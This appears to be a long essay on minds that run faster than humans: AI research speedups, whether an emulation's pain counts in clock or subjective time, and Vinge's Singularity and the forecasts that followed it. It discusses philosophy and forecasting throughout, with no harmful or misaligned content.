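Success varied even more between kinds of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

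A rough calculation shows how such a gap limits the overall speedup. Suppose a researcher used to divide the day equally between the two kinds of task, and now spends no time on tasks an agent completes but does all the others personally. Monitoring then takes 21% of the time it used to, and work on inference code takes 75%. Together they take 48%, so the researcher works about twice as fast overall and spends 78% of the remaining time on inference code. These figures would be the same if the agents ran a million times faster but failed at the same tasks.

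In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) predicted that the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. It named computing power as another limit. AI agents also still needed supervision, since people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

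Planning and judgment may not remain human work for long, however. Researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' research judgment and credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

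The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks that tests with clear right answers have made the agents look more independent than they are. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolates from benchmark scores to a time horizon of 26.7 hours for tasks that a model should complete 80% of the time. That is 133 times his central estimate from OpenAI's internal data, about 12 minutes. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and some of them may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse than they are.

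Progress can accelerate even while agents still fail at many tasks. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic removed from the published version much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

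When a company's research pace has only doubled, it is too early to look for a bottleneck in the work that can't speed up. If 90% of the research can speed up, the company doubles its overall pace once that part goes 2.25 times faster. If 99% can, that part needs to go 2.02 times faster, and the two cases are almost impossible to tell apart from outside. Once the part that can speed up is going a hundred times faster, the first company works about nine times as fast as before and the second about 50 times.

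## Does an hour of a fast mind's life count for more?

Suppose the emulation in the office, which runs a million times faster than a person, has a toothache. It has no teeth, but a model of a brain could produce the pain without them. The pain lasts one minute of clock time before an operator stops it. A visitor to the office has an equally intense toothache for an hour. Which of them suffered more?

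The visitor suffered 60 times as much as the emulation if we count clock time, but if we count subjective time, the emulation had 1.9 years of pain, almost 17,000 times as much as the visitor.

Both answers assume that the emulation feels something. If it isn't conscious, it had neither a minute of pain nor 1.9 years of it, and its speed isn't evidence either way. A person could be sure that emulations are conscious and have no idea how to weigh their time, or the reverse. The rest of this section assumes that the pain is real and covers only how to weigh it.

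Counting clock time is compatible with special relativity. Observers moving at different speeds can disagree about how long a pain lasted, but as Mogensen notes, they all agree on how much time passed on a clock that stayed with the sufferer.

### Why subjective time might count

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) gave one side of this dispute its usual name, the principle of subjective rate of time. The principle holds that when the length of an experience matters morally in itself, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". Bostrom and Yudkowsky proposed this without arguing for it. They thought existing moral rules don't settle the question because subjective time hardly varies between people, so nobody has had to choose between subjective time and clock time. They also proposed that a mind's material makes no difference to its moral status.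 That would give the emulation the same standing as a person with the same experiences, but it wouldn't settle how long the emulation's minute was.

Subjective time here means how much the brain has computed, not how long anything seems. Someone whose thoughts race on cocaine gets no extra subjective time. The basic processes in the brain probably run at their usual speed, so the person has more thoughts but spends less time on each.

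Other writers count felt duration, which would change the value of ordinary human lives too. Time seems to pass more slowly when people are in pain and more quickly when they enjoy themselves. Vacchablogga, who argues for counting subjective time in the blog post *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020), accepts that this supports pessimism, because everything bad in a life would count for more and everything good would count for less. Mogensen points out that the same effect could also explain why some philosophers think a period of intense suffering outweighs an equally long period of equally intense happiness.

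The blog post also gives a short argument for its view. If two experiences are exactly alike for the person who has them, they are equally good or bad. Five minutes of pain at the normal rate is exactly like ten minutes during which time seems to pass twice as fast, so the two are equally bad. An opponent will say that ten minutes contains more pain. Vacchablogga answers that more pain is worse only if everything else is equal, and here time seems to pass at a different rate. That answer is fair, but the argument won't persuade anyone who doubts that the two pains are exactly alike when one lasts twice as long.

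*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) applies the principle to resources. It lists nine ways in which digital minds could get far more well-being than people do from the same resources, including easy copying, low living costs, stronger pleasures and speed. Suppose an owner has enough hardware for a thousand emulations at human speed. By Hanson's rule, the same hardware could run one emulation a thousand times faster, and either choice yields a thousand subjective years per calendar year. But the fast run gives all those years to somebody who already exists. This matters to people who think morality is about making existing people happy rather than creating more happy people.

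In *The Subjective Experience of Time*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Schukraft (2020) reaches a similar view by considering animals. He argues that how bad an electric shock is depends on how much it hurts rather than how strong the current is, and that by the same reasoning it should depend on how long the pain feels rather than how long it lasts. On this view, the badness of a pain is its felt intensity multiplied by its felt duration.

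Schukraft put the chance that species differ in subjective time in ways that matter morally at about 70%. He thought songbirds and honeybees have 2 to 10 times as many subjective moments per second as people, so ten seconds of pain in a bee would count as much as 20 to 100 seconds of equally intense pain in a person. He called the research "admittedly quite speculative", since nobody had tested the idea directly in animals. He also estimated that the fastest animals experience time at most a hundred times as fast as the slowest. The emulation's million-fold speedup over a person is 10,000 times larger than that ratio.

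Mogensen thinks the comparison with intensity fails. When someone touches a hot stove, the temperature of the stove is different from the intensity of the pain. Similarly, the pain may last an hour even if the hand leaves the stove after half a second. Schukraft is right that the pain matters in both cases and the stove doesn't, but we can still time the pain with a clock. To support the comparison, Schukraft would need to say that how long a pain seems to last matters more than how long it really lasts. The equivalent for intensity would be a pain that seems more intense than it is, and it's unclear what that would mean.

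### Sixty throbs or sixty million

Mogensen mainly asks what felt duration consists of, and whether that would make a pain worse. He begins with the theory of Arstila and Phillips, in which time feels slow to people who are thinking unusually fast compared with events around them. If two people have equally intense pains that last equally long by the clock, and the only difference is that one person's other thoughts and memories go by faster, Mogensen sees no reason to call that person's pain worse. Thoughts can affect pain, for example when somebody dreads the next hour of it, but probably by making it more intense, and the two pains here are equally intense.

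The example of the emulation gives some support to this. The emulation thinks a million times as much per event in the office as in the simulated house, but it would be very odd if moving to the house made its toothache a millionth as bad.

In *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis written largely in reply to Mogensen, Kalish suspects that readers agree with Mogensen because they mistakenly imagine only a racing mind when asked about faster thinking. If somebody sped up your thoughts one kind at a time, your mind would at first seem to race. But when the change reached the thoughts with which you take in the world, the world would seem to slow down instead.

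In an emulation, the pain speeds up along with everything else. If the toothache throbs once per subjective second, a person would feel 60 throbs in a minute of clock time and the emulation would feel 60 million. Mogensen's argument about the thoughts that accompany a pain is plausible, but it is much harder to believe that 60 million throbs are no worse than 60.

### Pain with gaps in it

Counting throbs is close to counting separate moments of experience, as in Merino-Rajme's theory. The emulation would have a million times as many moments of pain per minute as a person, but Mogensen asks why their number should matter.

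The idea that a moment of pain is the basic unit, and that more units make more pain, is hard to apply to experience without separate moments. Such experience seems possible, even if ours isn't like that. A mind that had it would have no countable moments, infinitely many, or perhaps a single one that lasted from waking until sleep. If it had only one, counting moments would make eight hours of pain no worse for it than one second. Mogensen concludes that something else must explain why more moments would be worse, and he considers two possibilities.

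A mind with more moments might notice brief peaks of pain that a slower one blurs together. Some philosophers think that badness rises faster than intensity, so that a pain twice as intense is more than twice as bad. Suppose badness is the square of intensity, and a pain has an intensity of 8 for one instant and 2 for the next. A mind that feels both has a total of 64 + 4 = 68. A mind that averages them feels 5 twice, for a total of 25 + 25 = 50. The first mind is therefore 36% worse off. But this explanation doesn't apply to a steady ache, which has no peaks to blur.

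The other possibility is that people are unconscious between moments, too briefly to notice. Let x be the length of a moment and y the length of the gap after it, so that pain fills a share x / (x + y) of the time. If a faster mind had the same moments with shorter gaps, it would be in pain for more of each minute. At worst it would have no gaps at all, and pain would fill the whole minute. Speed could therefore worsen the pain by at most a factor of

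(x + y) / x = 1 + y/x

If moments and gaps are equally long, the limit is 2, however fast the mind runs. For the limit to reach a million, gaps would have to take up all but a millionth of our waking lives, which means a person would be conscious for about 0.06 seconds in a 16-hour day.

Even the limit depends on moments keeping their length while the gaps shrink, which Mogensen sees no reason to believe. In an emulation this looks false, because a faster computer would shorten both by the same factor. If gaps took up half of the slow run, they would take up half of the fast one too, and the toothache would be felt for 30 seconds of the minute at either speed. And as Mogensen says, the explanation adds up the clock time during which the pain is felt, so it doesn't support measuring pain in subjective time.

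The limit would disappear if each moment of experience had no length, a point Kalish credits to Michael St. Jules. With no lengths to add up, we could only count the moments, and a million times as many would be a million times as much pain. Mogensen found the case interesting and said he would have to think about it more. Kalish thinks it's unlikely that moments have no length. Even a single nerve pulse takes time, so it's hard to see what in a brain could produce an experience that takes none.

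### Simone's life at different speeds

Many people find subjective time convincing because of a thought experiment about recordings. In Mogensen's version, tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, from birth to death. People then use the recording to simulate her life on several computers. One run takes decades and another less than an hour. At a million times human speed, a life of 80 years takes 42 minutes.

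Every simulated Simone has the same experiences in the same order, and none can tell how fast she is running. Intuitively, their lives feel equally good. If so, clock time can't be what counts, since their lives differ enormously in it.

Mogensen denies that the lives are equally good. He argues that we have to decide which moments to compare before we can say that two experiences are indistinguishable. Ten minutes into the 42-minute run, Simone is 19 years old. Ten minutes into an 80-year run, she is a newborn, so the two experiences are clearly different. If we compare the runs at the same age, they are indistinguishable, but then we have already decided to measure by subjective time.

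Perhaps it is enough that some way of pairing up the moments makes every pair indistinguishable. Mogensen tests this with a mind that feels nothing but one unvarying pain and remembers only the last few milliseconds. In one case the mind exists for a second, and in the other for two seconds. He pairs each time t in the shorter pain with

f(t) = 2t

in the longer one, so that half a second goes with one second, three quarters of a second with one and a half, and so on. Every moment in each pain has exactly one partner, and the mind couldn't tell any pair apart. By the proposed test, the two pains are therefore indistinguishable, yet two seconds of pain is clearly worse than one.

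The example shows that the test fails, but it doesn't support clock time over subjective time. Someone who counts subjective time also thinks the two-second pain is worse, because a mind that runs twice as long at the same speed has twice as much subjective time. Its computer also goes through twice as many steps, whereas all of Simone's runs have the same number. A defender of subjective time could therefore require the same computation as well as matching moments.

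Others argue that all the runs carry out the same computation, so Simone's life must go equally well at any speed. Mogensen answers, as he does about felt time, that the Turing machine is an incomplete model of a mind. This blocks the argument, but it gives no reason to think that, under a complete theory, Simone's slow life would contain a million times as much pleasure and pain as her fast one.

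Bostrom and Shulman (2023) take the opposite view in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. They say that running a computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience, while running it twice produces twice as much. They present all their propositions as tentative and don't argue for this one.

The two views would also disagree about language models, if the models felt anything. The Ultrafast service runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times as fast as the standard service, with the same weights. By Bostrom and Shulman's rule, a reply would contain the same amount of experience on either service. By clock time, the slower reply could contain up to 14 times as much. Neither calculation shows whether the model feels anything.

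### A lifetime in an arcade

Kalish's main example comes from the cartoon series *Rick and Morty*. A player in an arcade takes off a headset and remembers that the life they have just lived, with its friendships, losses and decades of work, was a game that took a few minutes. If clock time is what matters, all the joy and suffering in that life count as only a few minutes' worth. On that view, an 80-year life that took 42 minutes would count for a millionth as much as the same life lived at human speed.

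Kalish compares this player with two others who play an ordinary game for the same few minutes. The machine also gives one of them false memories of a long life. Measured by clock time, all three have the same total happiness if their average happiness was the same. Most people would say that the fast player lived a life and the player with false memories only seems to remember one. Kalish admits that this is hard to justify, because those two players are in the same state when they take off their headsets, and no single moment of the fast life contains the extra value.

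The example is persuasive partly because it includes things that nobody measures in minutes. A player who raised a child in the game or worked out a proof did so however fast the machine was running. Mogensen's conclusion is about pleasure and pain, so he could accept that the fast life contained as much love and achievement as a slow one.

An example with nothing but pain avoids this complication. Suppose a player has to choose between an hour of toothache at human speed and 42 minutes of it at a million times human speed. If only clock time counts, the 42 minutes are better. Hardly anyone would choose them, since they would mean waking up with toothache on more than 29,000 simulated mornings. Mogensen thinks our intuitions about felt duration are unreliable because we have only a hazy idea of what it is. But we have a clear idea of what those mornings would involve, and the choice seems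 to me the best evidence against counting only clock time.

Kalish also tries to explain why subjective time should count. One way to think about well-being is as something the world contains, with people as its containers. Another is to start with the people and ask how much happens to them. If E(t) is how good or bad an experience is at time t, the first approach adds it up over clock time:

total = ∫ E(t) dt

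The second adds it up over the life of the person, where T is subjective time and T′(t) is the speed-up factor:

total = ∫ E(t) T′(t) dt

Suppose a mind running at a million times human speed feels a pain of −5 per second for one minute of clock time. The total is −300 if we count clock seconds and −300 million if we count the seconds the mind experiences.

When Kalish presented this idea to Mogensen, Mogensen asked why we should identify a person with their thoughts rather than their feelings. If people are their feelings, we can't measure how much pain they have had against a separate stream of thought. Kalish replies that clock time may be the wrong way to measure feelings as well, and compares them to a hormone. A brain that uses up 1,000 molecules of a hormone would still use 1,000 if it ran at half the speed. But if somebody photographed the brain every second and added up the molecules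 in all the pictures, the total would be twice as high for the slower run, even though it used the same amount of hormone.

This shows that clock time isn't the only sensible measure of what a brain does, but it doesn't show that pain is like a hormone. Pain might be more like the light from a lamp, which doubles in total when the lamp burns for twice as long.

### Slowing down and stopping

If the operator pauses the emulation in the middle of its toothache and restarts it an hour later, the pause adds no pain, because the computer computed nothing during it. A commenter on *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen's EA Forum summary of the paper, argued that a slow processor pauses in much the same way. When engineers lower a chip's clock speed, signals cross the chip as quickly as before, but the chip waits longer before the next step.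 If an hour's pause adds no pain, neither do a billion tiny ones, so slowing the emulation by pausing it after every step adds no pain either.

Someone who counts clock time could agree and count only the time when the chip is working. Slowing the chip's clock would then add nothing to the pain. But faster circuits shorten the steps as well as the waits, and the commenter's argument doesn't apply to the steps.

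Very slow minds create more problems for measuring pleasure by clock time. If a clock second of pleasure counts the same at any speed, running contented emulations as slowly as possible creates the most happiness for a given amount of computing, because slow ones need so little. At Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest useful speed, a ten-billionth of ours, one subjective second takes 317 years. That pleasant second would count as 317 years of pleasure, but if the operator stopped the emulation completely, the time it was stopped would count for nothing. Counting only the time when the chip is working would avoid this result, but it would also remove much of the difference between the two views.

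Measuring welfare in subjective time has extreme consequences too. A minute of the emulation's toothache would matter as much as a million people having the same toothache for that minute. Shulman and Bostrom note that a simple utilitarian who followed the theory strictly would give all resources to such minds and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. They prefer a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. They expect digital minds to create so much wealth that the compromise would give humans at least 90% of what they could want.

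### Acting under uncertainty

In his summary, Mogensen puts the chance that animals differ in subjective time in morally relevant ways at 10% to 30%, against Schukraft's 70%. His estimate is lower because he has more doubt that the variation matters morally, not that it exists. He concludes that we should give less weight to small, fast birds and significantly less to fast digital minds.

His doubts may make less practical difference than that suggests. If there is a 20% chance that the emulation's minute counts as a million minutes and an 80% chance that it counts as one, then its average weight is:

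0.2 × 1,000,000 + 0.8 × 1 = about 200,000 minutes

At 70% it would be about 700,000, and even at 1% about 10,000. Mogensen's figure was for animals, so he might choose a lower one for emulations. Many people distrust averages in which a small chance of an enormous number outweighs everything else. But anyone who uses them would need to be almost certain that clock time is the right measure before treating the emulation's minute like a human one.

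The table shows what each view implies for an emulation that runs a million times faster than a person.

| Event | Counting clock time | Counting subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| One minute of toothache | 1 minute | 1.9 years |
| Ten minutes of pain before help arrives | 10 minutes | 19 years |
| A life of 80 subjective years | 42 minutes | 80 years |
| Four years in prison by the court's clock | 4 years | 4 million years |
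| Four years in prison by the prisoner's own clock | 2 minutes | 4 years |
| A one-hour pause | Nothing | Nothing |

A law that promised every emulation a human lifespan would have to specify calendar or subjective years. Eighty calendar years would be 80 million subjective ones. If a company had to switch off its computers in a day, it could give the emulation another 2,738 subjective years by running it at full speed until then. If pleasure is measured by clock time, the emulation would get no more of it from that day than it would at human speed, though it could still finish a great deal of work.

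Measuring suffering by clock time would also make some of it seem suspiciously easy to prevent. If an emulation had to go through a painful subjective year, its owner could run that year in 32 seconds and claim to have removed nearly all the pain, even though the emulation would still experience a full year of it.

Whether we use objective or subjective time also affects how long a mind has wanted something. Bostrom (2006), in *Desire, time and ethical weight*, holds that a long-held desire carries more ethical weight and that its length should be measured in subjective time. By that standard, an emulation running a million times faster than us that had wanted freedom for one minute of our time would have wanted it for 1.9 years.

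Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether an emulation with a four-year prison sentence should serve objective or subjective years. The answer probably depends on the purpose of the sentence. For an emulation running a million times faster than a human, four objective years would be four million subjective years, which would be monstrous if the aim were to make the prisoner suffer a fixed amount or have time to reform. But four subjective years would pass in about two minutes, which would be useless if the aim were to keep other people safe for four years. A court could satisfy both aims by running the prisoner at human speed, so that subjective and objective time matched. If safety were the only aim, it could pause the prisoner for four years.

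Pausing the emulation would also be the safest response to the toothache, because a pause adds no pain in either subjective or clock time. Slowing it down might not help. If the pain lasts until a repair is finished, a slower emulation spends less subjective time in pain but the same amount of clock time. If the pain has to run for a fixed number of steps, slowing down leaves the subjective time unchanged and lengthens the clock time.

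Pausing an emulation does have other drawbacks. The emulation would miss whatever happened in the meantime, and if nobody ever restarted it, the pause would be hard to distinguish from death. Its owner would therefore have to keep a copy of its exact state. Bostrom and Shulman recommend something similar for the most advanced current AI systems, so that people can later revive them and improve their lives. They suggest it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of a system's running cost on storing it.

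## Can people reason about a future with such minds in it?

A court deciding whether to slow down or pause an emulated prisoner has to guess what the prisoner would otherwise do. Vinge thought such guesses would soon stop working for the world as a whole. In his 1993 talk, he called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence the Singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He borrowed the word from mathematics and physics, where it marks a place where a simple, smooth model fails, but he didn't mean that anything would become infinite.

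### A story nobody could write

Vinge came to the idea as a novelist. In 1966 he published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with artificially raised intelligence. The obvious sequel was about the first human to get the same treatment. When Vinge tried to write something like it, the editor John W. Campbell replied: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's Law*, a page on LessWrong, reproduces Vinge's 1987 account of this. An author has to think of a cleverer character's thoughts before writing them down, and an author who could do that would be as clever as the character. Vinge advised other writers to keep such characters offstage, or to show them as children, in disguise or senile.

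This is a much smaller problem if the character is only fast. According to *Vinge's Law*, the novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. Ninety days of work at eight hours a day is 2.6 million seconds, which a mind a million times faster than ours would finish in 2.6 seconds. An author could therefore portray such a mind honestly for a few seconds at a time. A one-minute scene would take more than eight years of full-time work.

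A blog post, *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (Classics of Science Fiction, 2025), calls Campbell's objection silly because he had published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed. But a writer who can describe a rocket without knowing how to build one still has to write a genius's conversation word by word.

Vinge's claim about history needs a further step, since a forecaster doesn't have to write anybody's dialogue. Vinge never stated this step, but it is probably that forecasts about society depend on what people want. Someone who predicts that a growing city will need more schools, for example, assumes that parents will want their children taught. If the most powerful participants in the future aren't human, we can't assume that they will want similar things. Dan Clemmensen raised this objection on a mailing list in July 1998,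 complaining that a paper of Hanson's began from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about the structure and motives of a superintelligence.

This step applies only weakly to emulations, which would start with human motives because they would be copies of humans. Both parts of the argument are therefore weakest for minds that differ from ours only in speed.

### Why Vinge set speed aside

Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence dealt with weak superhumanity, and thought people would make better guesses about the future by considering the strong kind. He expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows. He thought they could copy and merge parts of themselves, and that a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem it was working on.

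About 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of a human brain. If each fibre sends one pulse a second and each pulse counts as one bit, the halves exchange roughly 200 million bits a second. Speech carries about 39 bits a second at most, or about five million times less. If two emulations run a million times faster than people and talk to each other, both figures rise by a factor of a million and the ratio stays the same, so they are still two separate people having a conversation. If engineers widened the link between them until it carried as much as the one inside each brain, it would no longer be obvious how many people there were.

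Vinge thought such minds would upset ethics as well as forecasting. He argued that our ideas of good and evil assume isolated minds that don't change much and communicate slowly. We wouldn't know who has to keep a promise, for example, if the mind that made it had since merged with three others and split in two. He still thought some ethics would survive, and mentioned the mathematician I. J. Good's rule that we should treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us.

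All of this is a forecast about minds that Vinge considered unknowable. He later admitted that several of his reasons for this view depended on assumptions about what those minds would be like.

### What Vinge's critics thought they could predict

In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week open debate followed on a mailing list, as Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge remarked in his replies that people usually doubted whether anyone could build a machine with human intelligence. In this group, though, the most common objection was to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

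Bostrom pointed out that if people could know nothing about the world after the Singularity, they would have no reason to try to make it a good one, since they couldn't tell which actions would help. He thought a superintelligence would probably get its values from the people who built it, unless they made a serious mistake. Anyone who knew the builders' values would then have a rough idea of where the world was heading, though they might have no idea what it would feel like to live in it.

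The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that even a superintelligence must obey physical laws. For example, two groups of researchers proved in 1982 that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only physics known since the 1920s. Vinge had once suggested, possibly through a character in a story, that superhumans could reach any goal humans could state and measure, but he accepted that Nielsen's examples were exceptions. People can use such laws only to work out what superhuman minds can't do, however, and Nielsen was unsure how much anyone could say about their politics or economics.

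Hanson objected to Vinge's comparison of people to goldfish, which was meant to show how little we would understand such minds. Goldfish don't understand us because they can't think abstractly, whereas people can think abstractly and use language, so a cleverer mind could explain itself to us, at least in outline. On this view, understanding other minds depends on crossing a single threshold, which humans have already crossed.

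Vinge said he had no "killer argument" against this. He settled for the milder claim that progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress, though he still intuitively favoured the stronger one. He had also begun to take seriously a less extreme kind of superhuman, whose conscious part is no deeper than a person's but can draw on extraordinarily good intuition. We can imagine such a mind fairly easily, because people already rely on mental processes they can't observe.

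In *Singularity* (Hanson, 1998), a message sent during the open debate, Hanson accepted the milder claim and said the real disagreement was about timing. He argued that most thoughtful people would admit they couldn't describe a world after another billion years of technological progress, but Vinge seemed to expect changes on that scale within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

A society of emulations that were sped-up but otherwise ordinary people could become very hard to predict within a few years, even if we understood every member well at the start. At a million times human speed, it would live through a million subjective years in every calendar year, and nobody can say what human societies will be like in a million years. At a thousand times human speed, a decade would hold 10,000 subjective years, about as long as people have farmed. The emulations' laboratories would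 still have to wait for slow experiments, so changes would come first in things that need only thought and talk, such as language, law and religion.

### An economist's forecast

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson tries to do what Vinge thought impossible. He assumes that brain emulations are cheap, that people can copy them and run them at different speeds, and that nobody understands brains well enough to improve them beyond a few tweaks. The last assumption keeps human psychology fixed and excludes strong superhumanity. Hanson then uses standard physics, economics and social science to answer one question after another, and combines the answers into a single consistent scenario.

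His estimate of how fast ems would typically run is a good example. Since a year of an em's work would cost about the same at any speed, employers can choose the speed for other reasons, such as job training. Hanson expects the em economy to double every few weeks, mainly because factories could produce workers as quickly as they produce machines. He says the ems' fast thinking should have little effect on growth. Jobs would change as the economy grew, and an em that ran too slowly would have outdated skills before its career ended. But an em that ran too fast couldn't talk naturally with colleagues across a city.

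The table shows both effects for an economy that doubles every four weeks.

| Speed-up factor | Subjective time for the economy to double | Greatest distance for natural conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 weeks | 15,000 km |
| 250 | 19 years | 60 km |
| 1,000 | 77 years | 15 km |
| 4,000 | 307 years | 3.75 km |
| 1,000,000 | 77,000 years | 15 m |

Hanson takes about a thousand times human speed as typical because an em at that speed can fit a whole career into one doubling of the economy and talk naturally with anyone in its city. An em four times slower would see the economy double twice or more during its working life, and one four times faster could talk naturally only with others in its own district. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of four, but a typical speed of a million times ours would be hard to defend on these assumptions.

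An estimate like this depends on all of its premises. If four independent premises each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 0.8^4, or about 41%. Hanson's weakest premise is probably the growth rate, which he bases on how long factories take to produce their own weight in goods and on how growth sped up when people took up farming and then industry. If the em economy instead took a year to double, an em running at a thousand times human speed would notice no change in its job for centuries, and the training argument would allow much slower ems.

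The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, objected that Hanson assumes emulations would be as human as we are. Caplan asked why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most robot-like people they could find, humble workaholics with hardly any private life who would serve without complaint.

Hanson does expect strong selection, with most wages going to copies of the 1,000 most productive people, or one in eight million people today. He infers from studies of productive workers that these ems would tend to be married, religious and early risers. But such studies are weak evidence about people as unusual as one in eight million, and an employer who could copy anyone might well find someone highly productive with none of those traits. Caplan's objection is therefore serious for Hanson's chapters on love, politics and religion. It matters much less for the estimate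 of speed, because the time a signal takes to cross a city doesn't depend on the sender's traits.

### Knowing who will win

Yudkowsky takes a position between Vinge's and Hanson's. In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, he asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky couldn't predict either player's moves, and he would make the same guess for both in any position, but he could still predict that Kasparov would win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport through a strange city can't predict each turn, but can be confident of getting there.

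*Vingean uncertainty*, another LessWrong page, compares the chess computer Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and you know so little about chess that you give each a probability of 5%. RandomBlue chooses its moves at random with those same probabilities. On every turn, you have the same expectations for both players' moves, yet you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. You would also suspect that a strange move by Deep Blue was better than it looked, but take the same move by RandomBlue for a blunder.

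Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* thought intelligence wasn't special in letting us predict an outcome without knowing the steps. One pointed out that a thermostat set to 20 °C lets us predict a room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. Another noted that a pinball ends up in the hole at the bottom, whatever it hits on the way. A third replied that the pinball is different, because someone who knew the odds of every bounce could work out where it would end up. As RandomBlue shows, knowing the odds of each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to predict the outcome of his game, because we also need to know that he is trying to win. The thermostat is a better comparison, since its heating responds to whatever has happened to the room, but this only confirms that we need to know the goal.

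To predict an outcome this way, we have to know what the other mind wants and how to tell whether it has succeeded. The mind must also be capable enough to succeed, and the goal must be possible. Deep Blue can't win with only a king left, however well it plays. In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, we can predict good moves as well as the result, because we know the best play ourselves.

Vinge could predict that his prisoner would escape, even though he couldn't say what "helpful advice" the prisoner would use to get out. He knew that a person locked in a house would want to leave. Predicting what a mind would achieve would be much harder if nobody knew its aims, but we could still guess something. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of an alien machine that contains superconducting cables. We could infer that it moves electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity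 is for.

Knowing who will win a chess game doesn't tell you most of what will happen in it. The winner may keep nearly all their pieces or sacrifice most of them, so you can't tell whether a particular pawn will survive. Similarly, people may be right about what much faster minds will achieve and still not know how they themselves will fare in a world run by those minds.

### Is a faster human like a bat?

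*YouCannotWriteThatStory*, a short note about Campbell's letter, compares the unwritable story with a question the philosopher Thomas Nagel asked. In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), Nagel argued that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Bats find their way by listening for echoes of their own cries, a sense people don't have. We can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in our mouths and hanging upside down all day. But that tells us only what it would be like for a person to live as a bat does, and Nagel wanted to know what it is like for the bat.

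In Vinge's claim, it is easy to confuse predicting what minds will do with knowing what it is like to be them. A zoologist can predict how a bat will chase a moth without knowing how an echo feels to it. Similarly, Hanson could be right about em cities without knowing what it is like to be an em. A novelist might understand an em's inner life very well and still be unable to predict how a million ems would affect rents.

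Nagel thought people can often tell what someone else's experience is like, because they are similar enough to that person to take up their point of view. This works less well the more another creature differs from us.

By that standard, a fast emulation in a simulated house is hardly alien to us in the way a bat is, unless Peacocke was right that we experience absolute durations. The emulation in the office has had experiences no person has had, such as waiting 1.9 years for a visitor to finish a minute's conversation. But it has human thoughts about what it sees, and anyone who has waited months for a letter has some idea of its situation. It can also slow down and, unlike a bat, describe its experience to us in our own language.

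Nagel hoped that people might one day find ways to describe experiences to those who can't have them, and thought the structure of perception would be the easiest part to describe. The order and relative length of events are part of that structure. A difference in speed may therefore be one of the easiest differences between minds to explain, far easier than a sense that humans lack.

An emulation could still become harder for us to understand as it aged, as a bat is. After a thousand subjective years with only other emulations for company, it might have concerns and a language that we could barely follow. At a million times human speed, those years would pass in about nine hours, so someone who knew the emulation well in the morning might find it unfamiliar by evening.

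### The forecasts in late 2026

Vinge knew that enthusiasts had been predicting intelligent machines for thirty years. To avoid being accused of moving his dates, he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. *How We're Predicting AI*, a later study of 95 forecasts of when AI would arrive, found that experts' forecasts looked no different from non-experts'. It also found some support for the joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away.

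Vinge, who died in 2024, expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and his forecast has held up better than that joke suggests. It didn't arrive before 2005, and by late 2026 AI models had proved a conjecture that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1991. But AI agents that year failed at most of the inference code that OpenAI's researchers gave them, so they don't yet surpass people at everything. Whether superhuman intelligence has arrived depends on how we define it, and the forecast period has four years left.

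Vinge based his dates on a forecast about hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants agreed that computers would match the brain's processing power in 10 to 40 years. Vinge expected the software to come later, because it would take many false starts. Nvidia's H100 chip, which by a common estimate performs about as many operations a second as the brain, appeared in 2022.

In 1998 Vinge described some signs to watch for. If programmers kept engineering large systems in the old way, he would bet on software improving only with the logarithm of the computing power behind it. If they began to get results from unpredictable, more biological methods, the Singularity was probably on its way, and he thought animals might be the best comparison for the most powerful systems within 10 or 15 years. Vinge expected one sign or the other, but both have appeared. Neural networks, which engineers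 train instead of writing line by line, took over AI research from about 2012. Yet returns to computing have often been logarithmic. For example, o1's exam scores rose with the logarithm of its thinking time.

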